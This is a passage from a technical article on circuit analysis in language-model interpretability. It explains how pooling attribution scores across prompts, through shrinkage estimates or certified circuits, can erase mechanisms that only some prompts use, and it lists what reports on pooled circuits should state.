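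When prompts differ little and the estimates are noisy, w is close to 0 and every prompt's estimate ends up near the mean. As prompts differ more, w approaches 1, until the estimates hardly move. In PROFUMO, the amount of shrinkage can differ by location, so the group mean has less influence where people vary more.

Suppose the model uses an edge on only 5 of 100 prompts, and the edge's true score is 1 on those prompts and 0 on the rest. The mean is 0.05 and τ² is 0.0475. If v is 0.25, then w is about 0.16, and an estimated score of 1 shrinks to about 0.20. Any cutoff above 0.20 removes the edge from that prompt's circuit.

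The average squared error over all 100 prompts still falls from 0.25 to 0.04, because the 95 prompts that don't use the edge now have scores close to zero. On the five prompts that do use it, the squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.64. A researcher who chose the method with the lowest overall error would choose the one that erased the rare mechanism.

Better measurements solve the problem. Averaging the scores from eight versions of each prompt, each with different names, lowers v to about 0.03 and raises the shrunken score to 0.62, provided the errors are independent. A model that allows for prompts with no effect, as PROFUMO does for people, would then estimate the score at almost exactly 1. With only one version of each prompt, even that model would estimate 0.28, because a single high score is more likely to be an error than a sign of a rare mechanism. Exact patching removes the estimation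 error, so the best use of a group estimate may be to choose which prompts to patch.

### Which of these methods circuit researchers have tried

No published circuit study appears to have used prevalence inference or random-effects model selection. Li and Subramani come close to prevalence inference when they count how many per-input circuits contain a unit, but they use the count to build a task circuit and don't estimate the share of circuits containing that unit in a wider population.

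Méloux and colleagues suggest shrinkage and a probability distribution over whole circuits as future work. They also propose penalising edges whose scores vary across the dataset. This penalty would favour a core that every prompt uses, but it would also penalise both A and B.

The most developed approach describes the inputs as a mixture of groups. Rai and colleagues group prompts by their attribution scores before pooling, and treat each group as a hypothesis to test. The groups separated different tasks cleanly. Within a task, they were most informative for pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit worked on the other. For other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

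A newer method measures something that is easy to confuse with prevalence. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete each example from a dataset with probability d, find a circuit from what remains, and repeat this many times. If an edge appears in more than a share τ of the runs, they certify it as part of the circuit. If it is absent from more than that share, they certify it as outside, and otherwise they make no decision. With high confidence, each certified decision would survive any r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

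r = log(1.5 − τ) / log d, rounded down

With τ = 0.95 and d = 0.9, r is 5. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate.

Suppose a researcher applied this method to 1,000 prompts, 700 of which use edge A and 300 of which use edge B, and kept edges with a mean above 0.5. Each run would include about 100 prompts, and A's mean would almost always be close to 0.7. The method would certify that A is in the circuit and B is not. Both decisions would be correct, because changing five prompts could not alter them, but 300 of the prompts would not use A.

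### What to report with a pooled circuit

Most of what a reader needs is already available once researchers have computed scores for each input. A report of a pooled circuit should state:

- which inputs it covers, including the templates, the share of each kind of prompt, the counterfactuals and any prompts the researchers excluded because the model answered them wrongly;
- whether the claim is about an average, a share of inputs, a set of families or a shared core, and which pooling rule and cutoff produced the circuit;
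- how much each important edge's score varies across inputs, and how much of that variation remains when the researchers patch a sample of prompts exactly;
- the share of inputs that use the edge or mechanism, with a confidence interval that allows for prompts from the same template being similar;
- faithfulness on each kind of input and on the worst individual inputs, as well as the average;
- how many inputs the circuit fails on, what they have in common, and whether another circuit works for them;
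- how much the circuit changes when the researchers resample the prompts, for which Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap datasets, and when they change the settings;
- if there are several families, a rule for assigning new inputs to them, with its accuracy on inputs that played no part in forming the families.

A summary of the results for the 100 prompts could report that the model uses A on an estimated 70% of prompts from this distribution (95% interval 60% to 79%), and that A's edges have a mean score of 0.7. It could add that on the 30 exceptions in the sample, the model uses B, and A alone recovers none of the logit difference.
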